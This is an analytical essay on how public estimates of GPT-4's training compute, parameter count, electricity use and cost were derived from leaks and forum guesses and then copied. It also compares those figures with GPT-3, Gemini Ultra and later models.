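More careful estimates started from the hardware. In February 2023 a forum user published *GPT-4 Predictions*, a simulation that assumed 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for one to six months. It gave a median of 5.63 × 10^24 FLOP. One reader objected that Microsoft had already announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI in May 2020. According to another, Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that OpenAI was training GPT-5 on 25,000 GPUs and implied that it had used most of them for GPT-4. This reader took the midpoint of 10,000 and 25,000 and thought it entirely possible that GPT-4 had used more than 15,000.

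OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In a forum thread about the release, a commenter made this estimate:

25,000 chips × 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The commenter credited the 25,000 chips to "the JP Morgan note". When someone asked where to find it, the reply linked to a discussion of the Morgan Stanley note, so the commenter had named the wrong bank. The commenter also applied the full chip count to GPT-4, although according to the earlier reader it was the count for GPT-5. With 17,500 chips and everything else unchanged, the result would have been 2.0 × 10^25.

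The 90-day training time was also a guess. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the commenter reasoned that GPT-3.5 had used the same machine before that, leaving three or four months at most. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 available on 15 March 2022, so GPT-4 could have trained for five months, and more likely six or more. A six-month run would double the compute estimate.

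Epoch AI also had a figure by then, an outside estimate of about 2.2 × 10^25. The February forecaster marked the forecast against it in *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, which other forum comments were already linking to on 17 March, three days after the release. The retrospective calls the estimate "the true value" and lists it in a table column headed "Reality". The same column gives 300 to 1,000 billion parameters, although OpenAI had disclosed no parameter count. The forecaster had inferred that range from estimated compute, test scores and scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to earlier models, that relate a model's performance to its parameters, data and compute.

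On 24 March, the news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters. A participant in *GPT-4 Specs*, a forum thread from that spring, doubted this and used scaling laws to work out what model size would make the best use of the compute Epoch AI had estimated. The answer was about 400 billion parameters. The reasoning was sound for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. But a mixture-of-experts model can have several times as many parameters as it uses for each token, so Epoch AI's estimate and Semafor's report could both have been correct.

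### From a podcast to the SemiAnalysis article

The claim that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts reached a wide audience on 20 June 2023, when George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, made it on the podcast Latent Space. Hotz said he knew little about how OpenAI trained GPT-4 beyond "some rough numbers on the weights and stuff". When a host then suggested that the model had a trillion parameters, Hotz answered that it had 220 billion "in each head" and was an eight-way mixture.

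Soumith Chintala, one of the founders of the machine-learning software PyTorch, responded on Twitter that he "might have heard the same". He guessed that people passed such information around but did not want to say it out loud. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) treated his reply as a reason to find the rumour credible, but it suggests only that the rumour was circulating among well-connected engineers. Neither Hotz nor Chintala named a source, so it is unclear whether they had heard it from different people.

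Others then multiplied 8 by 220 billion. Weights & Biases' *AI Expert Speculates on GPT-4 Architecture*, dated the day after the podcast, gives the total as 1.76 trillion parameters. The blogger Rickard did the same multiplication but mistakenly got 1.2 trillion. Thompson (2023), who keeps a web page of specifications for GPT-4, adopted 1.76 trillion but described it as 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, when it is ten times. The 5.7 matches the older figure of one trillion, and the footnote to the new figure still cites Semafor's report of the old one.

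The detailed leak came on 10 July, from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry. One of its writers had already published Patel (2023), *The AI Brick Wall* in January, on the techniques that GPT-4 would use to grow beyond conventional designs. The new article was Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They attributed their information to "many sources" and named none. The free part of the article stops just before the technical figures, but by the next day someone had put a copy of the full text on the code-sharing site GitHub. It contains these numbers:

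| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 × 10^12 |
| Experts | 16, with about 1.11 × 10^11 parameters each; two work on each token |
| Parameters shared by all tokens | about 5.5 × 10^10 |
| Active parameters | about 2.8 × 10^11 |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | about 1.3 × 10^13 |
| Chips | about 25,000 A100s |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilisation | 32 to 36 per cent |
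| Training compute | about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP |

Patel and Wong also estimated that the run cost $63 million, based on an assumed rental rate. They hedged some claims more than others. They introduced the total parameter count with "We believe", called the method for choosing experts "allegedly" simple, and wrote "we hear" about how OpenAI had divided the work among its chips. They qualified the figures for chips, duration, utilisation and compute only with a few signs for "about", though nothing in the article suggests that these figures were better sourced.

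### How the copies changed it

Few people read the paid article. Most saw its numbers in a since-deleted Twitter thread, which Thompson archived. The thread's author reproduced most of the technical text but left out "we hear" and added "Confirmed" to the heading on the mixture of experts. Patel and Wong had not named a source or shown a document to confirm any of their claims.

The thread also repeats an error from the article, which gave the computation per token as about 560 teraFLOP (TFLOP), where one TFLOP is 10^12 operations. At two FLOP for each of 280 billion active parameters, the correct figure is 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP, or 0.56 TFLOP, so the article's figure was a thousand times too high. Two people with separate information are unlikely to make the same mistake, so the shared error is evidence that one text came from the other.

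The Decoder updated its June article on 11 July to report that the leak was "confirming" most of what Hotz and others had shared. Both accounts describe GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with nearly 1.8 trillion parameters, but Hotz described eight parts of 220 billion each, while the later account described 16 experts of 111 billion each, used two at a time. Two of those experts total 222 billion parameters, close to Hotz's 220 billion, so he may have been repeating a garbled version of the description that SemiAnalysis later obtained in full. If so, both accounts come from the same description, and Hotz's does not corroborate the later one.

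Other copies added new errors. The headline of LongPort's *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023) puts GPT-4 at 18 trillion parameters, but the article describes the model as more than ten times the size of GPT-3, which fits 1.8 trillion. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4* lists the leaked numbers under "Key facts" and describes the training as running "continuously" for 90 to 100 days. Patel and Wong had written nearly the opposite, blaming the low utilisation partly on an "absurd number of failures" after which OpenAI had to restart from saved copies of the model.

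The compute figure also appears on a flashcard in *GPT-4*, a page of notes by Matuschak (2023), last updated on 13 July. The prompt is "GPT-4 FLOPs" and the answer is 2.1 × 10^25, with no range. A neighbouring card gives "A100 FLOPs" as 3.1 × 10^14, using "FLOPs" to mean operations per second rather than total operations.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* repeats the figures of 25,000 chips and 90 to 100 days carefully, using only a few extra words to say that "leaked data" analysed by SemiAnalysis "suggests" them.

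### Two calculations from one source

The leaked numbers are complete enough to calculate GPT-4's compute both from its hardware and from its parameters and tokens. Taking the middle of each range, the hardware gives:

25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Counting operations gives:

6 × 2.8 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

For Llama 2-70B, a similar match was some evidence that Meta's disclosures were roughly right. The match for GPT-4 is much weaker evidence, because all the inputs came from one article with anonymous sources, so it shows only that the numbers are consistent with one another. They would also have matched if someone had invented them carefully, though probably not if they had done so carelessly, or if an honest source had misremembered the number of tokens and worked out the rest from there.

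The two calculations also seem not to have been independent. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.07 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.74 × 10^25 in 100 days. Dividing the total from parameters and tokens by these figures gives 36 per cent and 32 per cent, the two ends of the leaked range for utilisation. Patel and Wong, or whoever informed them, probably calculated the utilisation this way. The method is legitimate, and engineers with full access to the logs use the same division, but it means that the hardware calculation only reproduces the total used to derive the utilisation.

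By July 2023, much of this was available to people with no inside knowledge. The figure of 25,000 chips had circulated since the Morgan Stanley note, and Epoch AI's estimate since March. *GPT-4 Predictions* includes a table, averaged from DeepMind's published scaling laws, of the best model size and amount of data for a given compute budget. One row pairs 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP with 280 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, while the leak gives 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens.

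Even the podcast contained a version of the hardware figure. Hotz likes to measure computers in "persons", where one person is 20 petaFLOP/s (2 × 10^16 FLOP/s), and one of the hosts put GPT-4's training at 100 person-years. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s would take 94 days to do that much computation. The host was speaking loosely and the match could be luck, but the remark came three weeks before the article.

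None of this shows that anyone made the numbers up. OpenAI's engineers also knew the scaling laws and might well have planned a run near that row of the table. Patel and Wong also described many details that no outsider could have derived, such as the batch size and how OpenAI split the model across groups of chips. But those details are the hardest to check, and outsiders could have derived the figures that they can check.

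### How Epoch AI's figure was made, and how good it is

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 2.1 × 10^25 from hardware and training duration, both of which it says it knows from "secondhand reporting". An estimate of about 2.2 × 10^25 was already public in March 2023, so the estimate did not originate in the SemiAnalysis article. People who cite the two figures as agreeing are right about the dates, but the agreement still proves little. The only specific chip count in wide circulation that March was the 25,000 from the bank's note, and Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis probably both drew on the same talk about OpenAI's cluster.

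Epoch AI treats the estimate as "Speculative" in its documentation but labels it "Low-precision" in a separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP. In that list, it keeps "Speculative" mainly for models to which it assigns no number, such as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI warns on the database's public page that speculative entries may rest on leaked sources. A reader who sees only the list would think GPT-4's figure is one grade better than the documentation implies.

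Taken literally, the "Speculative" interval runs from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its lower end is below the training compute of Llama 2-70B, a far weaker model, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. A narrower estimate is possible without the leak. If OpenAI had between 10,000 and 25,000 A100s, trained for three to seven months before August 2022, and reached a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, the total lies between 7.3 × 10^24 and 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a factor of 3 either side of Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25, and the total would reach either end only if all three inputs were wrong in the same direction. The upper chip count still depends on a bank's note that few people have read, and the lower one assumes that Microsoft's 2020 machine, or its successor, used A100s. Even so, Epoch AI's figure is probably right to within a factor of 3, though its second digit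 means very little.

Most later evidence concerns GPT-4's total number of parameters, but training compute depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens. At a presentation in 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide with a model called "GPT-MoE" that had 1.8 trillion parameters. Many people concluded that this was GPT-4, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* recounts. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and could well know the number, but it could also have picked a famous leaked figure as a realistic example. Even if the slide did show GPT-4, it would support only the estimate of total parameters.

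Windows Report adds that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the leak. OpenAI had refused to discuss the subject at all, so this would be expected whether or not the leak was accurate. Altman's early remarks don't help much either. In the session where the 100 trillion figure came up, he also indicated that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3. The leaked total parameter count is ten times GPT-3's, though the active count is only 1.6 times as large. But Altman was speaking well before the training run, and he told the same audience that the model would handle only text, whereas the released GPT-4 also accepts images.

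### Estimates that depend on GPT-4's

Epoch AI raised its derived estimate for Inflection-2.5 from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, to match the weaker Inflection-2. The adjustment is sensible, and it happens to lift the model to the threshold in the European Union's AI law. But it makes the entry inconsistent with the one for GPT-4, which is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection had stated that its model used 40 per cent of GPT-4's training compute, and the new estimate puts the share at 48 per cent.

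If the 40 per cent is exact and Inflection-2.5 took at least 10^25 FLOP, then GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25. That would be a valuable check if Inflection had known OpenAI's true figure. But Inflection was a competitor, and it made its comparison after the leak and Epoch AI's estimate were both public. It may have calculated the 40 per cent from one of those figures. In that case, multiplying 40 per cent by 2.1 × 10^25 gives a reasonable estimate of Inflection-2.5's compute but no information about GPT-4's.

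GPT-4's estimate also affected which other models Epoch AI examined. To find candidates for its list, Epoch AI searched test results for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models it treated as "known" to exceed 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Only Inflection-2 had a figure from its developer. If GPT-4 actually took less than 10^25 FLOP and scored lowest of the three on some test, the threshold for that test would have been too low. Epoch AI estimated each candidate's compute afterwards, so the error would probably have led to some wasted effort.

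By 2025, GPT-4's training compute was being used as a unit of measurement. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had already described a future run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP as exceeding GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, divided a data centre's capacity by the estimates for GPT-4 to calculate how many such runs it could complete each month. The result is correct for runs of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4 took a third of that, the same data centre could repeat its training more than 60 times a month. If it took three times as much, the data centre could repeat it about seven times.

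## Electricity figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4

Articles about AI's electricity use often cite 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) for training GPT-3 alongside 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 50,000 MWh, for training GPT-4. Google researchers calculated the GPT-3 figure from measurements that OpenAI gave them. The GPT-4 figure comes from multiplying the leaked chip count and training duration by the rated power of the servers. Both calculations use the same formula, but the inputs for GPT-3 are much better.

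### GPT-3: 1,287 megawatt-hours

The GPT-3 figure comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, the 2021 paper in which Google also corrected the five-car estimate. Its appendix gives the origin of every input:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Published by OpenAI |
| Speed achieved per V100 chip | 2.46 × 10^13 FLOP/s | Measured by OpenAI, shared privately |
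| Power per chip, including its share of the server | 330 watts | Measured by OpenAI, shared privately |
| PUE of Microsoft's data centre | 1.10 | Shared privately by OpenAI |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | Inferred from an Nvidia press release |
| Duration | 14.8 days | Calculated from the rows above |
| Carbon intensity of the grid | 0.429 kg per kWh | Assumed, the American average for 2020 |

The private information came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in February 2021. Dividing the compute by the speed gives the chip-hours, and the rest is multiplication:

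3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (2.46 × 10^13) ÷ 3,600 = 3,546,000 chip-hours

3,546,000 × 0.330 × 1.10 = 1,287,000 kWh, or 1,287 MWh

1,287 × 0.429 = 552 tonnes of CO2-equivalent

The 10,000 chips and 14.8 days, which people often quote as facts about GPT-3, don't affect the result. A thousand chips running for 148 days would use the same number of chip-hours. Google's researchers included a chip count only because their table had a row for it, and the duration follows from that choice. (Multiplying by the rounded 14.8 days gives 1,289 MWh.)

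The measured speed matters far more, as an estimate made without it a year earlier shows. *Carbontracker* (2020), which introduced a tool for tracking the energy use of training, applied the same method to GPT-3 in an appendix, starting from the same published compute. It assumed that each chip ran at its peak of 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and drew 250 watts, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.125. The result was 189 MWh, about a seventh of the later figure. Nearly all of the gap comes from speed, because OpenAI's chips ran at less than a fifth of that peak and so took over five times as long. Power draw accounts for most of the rest.

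The 330-watt figure is the most questionable input. It is supposed to include memory, fans, network equipment and the server's ordinary processors, yet it is only 10% above the V100's own 300-watt rating. Epoch AI's standard server overhead of 1.82 would give 546 watts and a total of about 2,130 MWh, but that overhead describes a later server at its rated maximum, while OpenAI measured a real run. The V100 averaged 325 watts across GPT-3 and a much smaller model, with very little variation between the two, which is some reason to trust the measurement.

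The 552 tonnes is less certain than the 1,287 MWh, since nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knew which grid had supplied the power. The grids supplying the Google data centres in the same paper emitted from 0.201 to 0.545 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, GPT-3's emissions would be between 259 and 701 tonnes.

Some copies of GPT-3's 1,287 MWh figure have introduced a small inconsistency. *The environmental impact of ICT* reproduces a table that compares GPT-3 with other models of similar size, including DeepMind's Gopher at 1,066 MWh and BLOOM at 433 MWh. GPT-3's figure includes the data centre's overhead, but the other two do not, because the table adds overhead in a later column. Without overhead, GPT-3's figure is 1,170 MWh.

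Later sources have mostly repeated the figure accurately, though. An explainer from MIT credits it to scientists at Google and Berkeley, calls it an estimate, and compares it with a year's electricity for about 120 average American homes. Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient* repeats the comparison with 120 homes but presents it as fact, without attribution. The omission does little harm because the underlying number is fairly good.

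### Where the 50 gigawatt-hours came from

In 2025 MIT Technology Review estimated that training GPT-4 used 50 gigawatt-hours of energy, which it compared with three days of San Francisco's electricity use. Masley objects that this comparison is unhelpful for a product with so many users, but the estimate itself needs at least as much scrutiny.

The earliest known use of the round figure is a blog post of 8 October 2023 from RISE, a Swedish state research institute. Minde (2023), in *Generative AI does not run on thin air!*, took 25,000 A100 chips, which fill 3,125 servers of eight chips each, and assumed 6.5 kilowatts per server for 100 days:

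3,125 × 6.5 × 100 × 24 = 48,750,000 kWh, or about 49 GWh

Minde rounded this to 50 and added nothing for cooling or power distribution. Minde wrote that OpenAI "has revealed" the figures for chips and days, but OpenAI had revealed neither. Both match the SemiAnalysis leak from three months earlier.

Two trade publications, PES and Data Center Dynamics, then quoted the passage at length, introducing it as a calculation of the "actual power used" to train AI models. Information from a leak had now been presented first as a disclosure by OpenAI and then as something close to a measurement. MIT Technology Review's 50 GWh probably comes from Minde's post, directly or through a copy, since the other calculations from the leak don't round to 50. By September 2025 the figure had risen slightly. Clark (2025) wrote in *How much energy does AI actually consume?*, in the Energy Institute's magazine,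 that GPT-4 had "apparently" taken over 50 GWh.

A second set of copied figures starts from the same servers and gives a range. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Consequences*, from the networking company Extreme Networks, gives 51,773 to 62,319 MWh and claims that GPT-4 took over 40 times as much energy as GPT-3. The lower number is what 3,125 servers at 6.5 kilowatts use in 90 days, multiplied by 1.18, presumably for PUE. The upper number should be the same calculation for 100 days, which gives 57,525 MWh. It matches 2,600 hours instead of the 2,400 in 100 days, so someone seems to have made a multiplication error. Social Media Today repeated the faulty upper number, reporting that training had required "up to 62,000 megawatt hours".

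In September 2025, the magazine of USENIX, an association of computing professionals, published the 90-day calculation without the 1.18 multiplier. The result is 43,875 MWh, but the article gave it as 43 gigawatts. A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, so this is the same kind of error as confusing FLOP/s with FLOP. It did little harm here because the article made the same mistake with the fuel burned by an airliner, so its comparison of the two (over 80 transatlantic flights) still holds.

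The International Energy Agency, whose statistics governments rely on, calculated its own, lower figure of 42.4 GWh in *Energy and AI* (2025). It started with 25,000 chips rated at 400 watts, which together draw 10 megawatts. Multiplying by 2.03 for the rest of the servers and by 1.09 for the data centre gives about 22 megawatts. The IEA then assumed, based on other research, that the equipment averaged 84 per cent of its rated power. It gave the duration as around 14 weeks, but the total matches 95 days, the middle of the leaked range of 90 to 100.

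The IEA's calculation is the most careful of those published and the only one to allow for servers drawing less than their rated power, but it is no more independent than the others. The IEA credited the chip count to Epoch AI, which says in its documentation that its knowledge of GPT-4's hardware comes from secondhand reporting. The IEA's 42 GWh and MIT Technology Review's 50 GWh both appear to start from the same 25,000 chips and much the same number of days, though a reader may well take them for two separate estimates that roughly agree.

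The IEA's caveats have also been lost as others repeated its figures. *AI's Energy Hunger Redraws Map of Global Power Demand* (Khattak) repeats the 22 megawatts, the 14 weeks and the 42.4 GWh for readers in the oil and gas industry, but omits the 84 per cent. Without it the figures are inconsistent, since 22 megawatts for 14 weeks is about 52 GWh.

### How far the GPT-4 estimate can move

With Epoch AI's current server overhead and a PUE of 1.1, the leaked inputs give:

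25,000 × 0.4 × 1.82 × 1.1 × 95 × 24 = 45,600,000 kWh, or about 46 GWh

Changing one input at a time moves the result as follows:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 46 GWh |
| 90 days, or 100 days | 43 GWh, or 48 GWh |
| 180 days | 86 GWh |
| 17,500 chips | 32 GWh |
| 10,000 chips | 18 GWh |
| Server overhead of 2.03 | 51 GWh |
| Server overhead of 1.1, the ratio implied by OpenAI's GPT-3 measurement | 28 GWh |
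| Servers averaging 84 per cent of rated power | 38 GWh |

For GPT-4, a server overhead of 2.03 is probably a better choice than 1.82, the figure Epoch AI has since replaced it with. The 1.82 comes from Nvidia's H100 server, and OpenAI is supposed to have used A100s. An A100 server is rated at 6.5 kilowatts and its eight chips at 400 watts each, or 3.2 kilowatts in total, which gives a ratio of 2.03. This is also why Minde and the IEA got such similar results from what look like different methods, because 3,125 servers at 6.5 kilowatts draw the same 20.3 megawatts as 25,000 chips at 400 watts times 2.03.

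If the leaked chip count and number of days are right, about 40 GWh is a better estimate than 50. The higher overhead, a PUE of 1.1, gives 51 GWh at rated power, but servers draw less than their rated power in practice. The IEA's figure of 84 per cent of rated power would lower the estimate to 43 GWh, and the 76 per cent that Newkirk and colleagues measured as an upper limit for H100 servers would lower it to 39 GWh.

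The rows for duration and chip count exaggerate the uncertainty in one respect, because they also change GPT-4's training compute. Running 25,000 chips for 180 days instead of 95 would mean nearly twice as many operations, unless the chips ran at about half the speed. If Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is correct, a longer run means fewer chips, as with GPT-3, and the energy depends on utilisation. With an overhead of 1.82, the run takes 50 GWh at 30 per cent utilisation and 30 GWh at 50 per cent.

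The range for GPT-4 is narrow, but it isn't reassuring because nobody has disclosed the model's compute. OpenAI published GPT-3's compute, so Google's researchers didn't need the chip count to estimate its energy use. GPT-4's compute is itself estimated from the number of chips and days of training, and if that estimate is wrong by a factor of 3, so is the energy figure.

*The environmental impact of ICT* cites an estimate for GPT-4 that lies far outside all of these, at 7,200 MWh and 3,088 tonnes of emissions. The emissions figure is the energy multiplied by 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the same US average that Google's researchers had used for GPT-3. The energy figure matches what 25,000 chips would use at 400 watts each for 30 days, with nothing added for servers or cooling, though other combinations would give the same total. Even at peak speed, those chips could not have performed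 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days.

### "Over 40 times"

The claim that GPT-4 took over 40 times as much energy as GPT-3 evidently comes from dividing 51,773 MWh by 1,287 MWh, which gives 40.2. But the two figures are different kinds of estimate. GPT-3's is based on a published compute total and the power OpenAI measured during training, while GPT-4's is based on a leaked chip count, a leaked duration and the maximum power the servers are built to draw.

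The GPT-3 and GPT-4 figures treat power differently, and using the same method for both halves the ratio between them. GPT-3's chips drew 1.1 times their rated power, including the power used by the rest of the server. If GPT-4's did the same, its training took 28 GWh, which is 21 times GPT-3's figure. Applying Epoch AI's server overhead to both models also gives 21, since GPT-3's total then rises to 2,130 MWh. Either method could be wrong, but each treats the two models the same way. GPT-4's compute is also uncertain, and an error of a factor of 3 in either direction would put the ratio anywhere from 7 to 64.

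The precise figure of "40 times" has no basis, but GPT-4 almost certainly took much more electricity to train than GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that it took 67 times the compute, and newer chips that ran closer to their peak speed offset only part of that increase.

A comparison of the two models can also be wrong when both figures come from one document. Minde's post gives 114 MWh for GPT-3, which would mean that training GPT-4 used about 440 times as much energy. Minde estimated GPT-3's energy by scaling down GPT-4's in proportion to compute, but counted all 1.7 trillion of GPT-4's parameters as active. This made GPT-4's compute about six times too high, and so the GPT-3 estimate about six times too low. With the leaked number of active parameters, the same method gives roughly 700 MWh for GPT-3. At the other extreme, *The environmental impact of ICT* gives 1,287 MWh for GPT-3 and 7,200 MWh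 for GPT-4, a ratio of less than 6.

### Figures for later models

Published figures for newer models are larger, but few developers appear to have metered the electricity. Luccioni and colleagues list pre-training energy ranging from 0.8 MWh for a tiny Ai2 model to 3,500 MWh for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They count both figures as direct disclosures, a category that includes estimates from a chip's rated power as well as measurements.

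Meta's 3,500 MWh looks like an estimate of that kind. It exactly equals 5 million chip-hours multiplied by the H100's rated 700 watts, with nothing added for the rest of the server or the building. Adding Epoch AI's server overhead and a PUE of 1.08 would raise it to about 6,900 MWh. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 8,930 tonnes of emissions would correspond to roughly 21 GWh on an average American grid. That is about half of the GPT-4 estimates, but if Meta again counted only the chips, the difference in electricity use between the two models is much smaller.

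Training the largest model in the IEA's analysis, which the agency does not name, drew up to about 154 megawatts and used about 310 GWh. Both numbers are calculations from Epoch AI's data, and the second again assumes 84 per cent of rated power. The IEA also estimated a total of 1,700 GWh for 283 large models trained since 2020. It multiplied power by duration for models where it had both. For models with only a training compute figure, it inferred the energy from the relationship between compute and energy in the first group, and it gave every remaining model the average of the others. The IEA presents the total as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems fair. Even if the true total were ten times higher, training these models would have taken only about 1 per cent of the electricity that data centres used over the period.

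Figures based on metered power are mostly older and smaller. Google's researchers measured 232 MWh for the chatbot Meena, 179 MWh for the mixture-of-experts model Switch Transformer and 86 MWh for the language model T5, all trained in 2019 and 2020. Luccioni and colleagues found that direct disclosure of energy or emissions, metered or not, peaked in 2022 at 10 per cent of notable models. In May 2025 they looked at the 20 most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Only one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had energy or emissions data from its developer.

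## Cost figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The leaked chip count and training duration behind GPT-4's electricity figures have also been used to produce several estimates of its cost. Published figures for training it range from $40 million to "more than" $100 million, and one estimate for buying the hardware is $800 million. The figures differ mostly because people counted different things. Depending on the definition of cost, Google's Gemini Ultra, released in late 2023, cost either nearly two and a half times as much as GPT-4 or a quarter less.

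### The prices of GPT-4

The best-known figure for GPT-4's training cost, more than $100 million, comes from an answer Sam Altman gave at an MIT event, where Lex Fridman interviewed him by video. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) dates the event to 13 April 2023. According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, people had been speculating that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. When asked about this, Altman replied that it had cost more than that and did not elaborate. The $100 million therefore came from the speculation, and Altman added only that the cost was higher. His answer could have covered the final training run, all the work leading up to it, or the chips themselves.

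Later accounts credit Altman with the number. The *AI Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says Altman mentioned a training cost of over $100 million. The wording is logically sound, but a reader would assume that Altman chose the figure and knew what it included.

The SemiAnalysis leak of July 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, based on an assumed rental price of $1 an hour per A100. That implies 63 million chip-hours, or 105 days on 25,000 chips, slightly longer than the 90 to 100 days given in the same article.

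Stanford HAI gives $78 million for GPT-4, and one of its charts gives $78,352,034, which is more precise than this kind of estimate can justify. Epoch AI calculated the figure as a cloud-rental cost, using the advertised price for a three-year commitment. If the hours came from the middle of the leaked range, 57 million GPU-hours, the price was about $1.37 an hour. In that case, the $63 million and $78 million estimates multiply the same hours by different prices, so their rough agreement is no evidence that the hours are right.

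The $40 million comes from Cottier and colleagues, who include the two Epoch AI researchers behind the Stanford figures. They published it within weeks of the $78 million. It is the amortised cost. Their published inputs come close to reproducing it when combined with the leaked hours. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers gives about $30,600 per chip. By the time training started, about 1.75 years after the chips became available, newer hardware had cut that value to about $17,400:

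17,400 × (57,000,000 ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 ≈ $36 million

Electricity adds about $3 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American industrial price.

At the same $30,600 per chip, buying the 25,000-chip cluster would have cost $766 million, close to the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues report. They also estimate that the hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, was $90 million. Across the four models they studied in this way, hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the development cost, and staff made up most of the rest. At those shares, GPT-4's development would have cost about $140 million to $190 million. Altman's answer is consistent with both this total and the purchase price. It contradicts the $40 million only if he meant the final run alone.

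### How Cottier and colleagues priced the runs

Cottier and colleagues started from 796 models in Epoch AI's database. They kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023, then selected the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when released. This rule is useful because adding small models to the database does not change the result. Most of the other rules they tried gave similar growth in costs.

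The researchers collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of chip, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental. With only about two purchase prices per chip, they often had to use a price from another date or for similar hardware. When they asked cloud companies for quotes, they found that large customers could negotiate rental prices substantially below the advertised ones, so they used the three-year price even for runs that lasted a few months.

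The amortisation has little effect on the result, although it looks like the most arbitrary step. Varying the chips' annual depreciation rate between 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude lowered the costs by 15 per cent or raised them by 10 per cent on average. A faster rate lowers a chip's value when training starts but increases the share of that value that the run uses up, so the two effects partly cancel. Assumptions about when developers bought their chips and started training changed the costs by 10 per cent at most.

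The electricity estimate assumes that GPU servers draw 75 per cent of their rated power on average, close to the upper limit of 76 per cent that Newkirk and colleagues later measured. On average, energy made up 9 per cent of the amortised cost, the AI chips 44 per cent, the rest of the servers 29 per cent and the network 17 per cent. The method leaves out the building, the people who run it, interest on loans and the cost of acquiring training data.

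Only the development estimates, which cover GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, include staff costs. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra, then guessed how much of their time each had spent on the model. For most models they assumed a median of 20 per cent, with a range of 5 to 80 per cent. They estimated median annual pay at $330,000, including equity. Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost, or 19 to 33 per cent without equity. Gemini Ultra had the highest percentage, which they consider unusual. Contributor lists are a poor substitute for payroll records, and valuing equity in a private company such as OpenAI adds another guess.

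Cottier and colleagues give an interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. For models trained on Google's chips, the interval is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. The paper gives no interval for rental costs, though they depend on the same uncertain chip-hours.

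Only two models had independently reported costs to check against:

| Final training run | Reported or inferred cost | Rental estimate | Amortised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| BLOOM | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million to $0.9 million |

The OPT-175B cost comes from Meta's training log, which records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour. For BLOOM, the researchers multiplied the project's €3 million grant by the final run's share of the energy. The amortised method's estimates were too low for both models, while the rental method's were too high for one and too low for the other. Both models were trained on Nvidia chips, so neither tests the part of the method that matters most for Gemini Ultra, which was trained on Google's TPUs.

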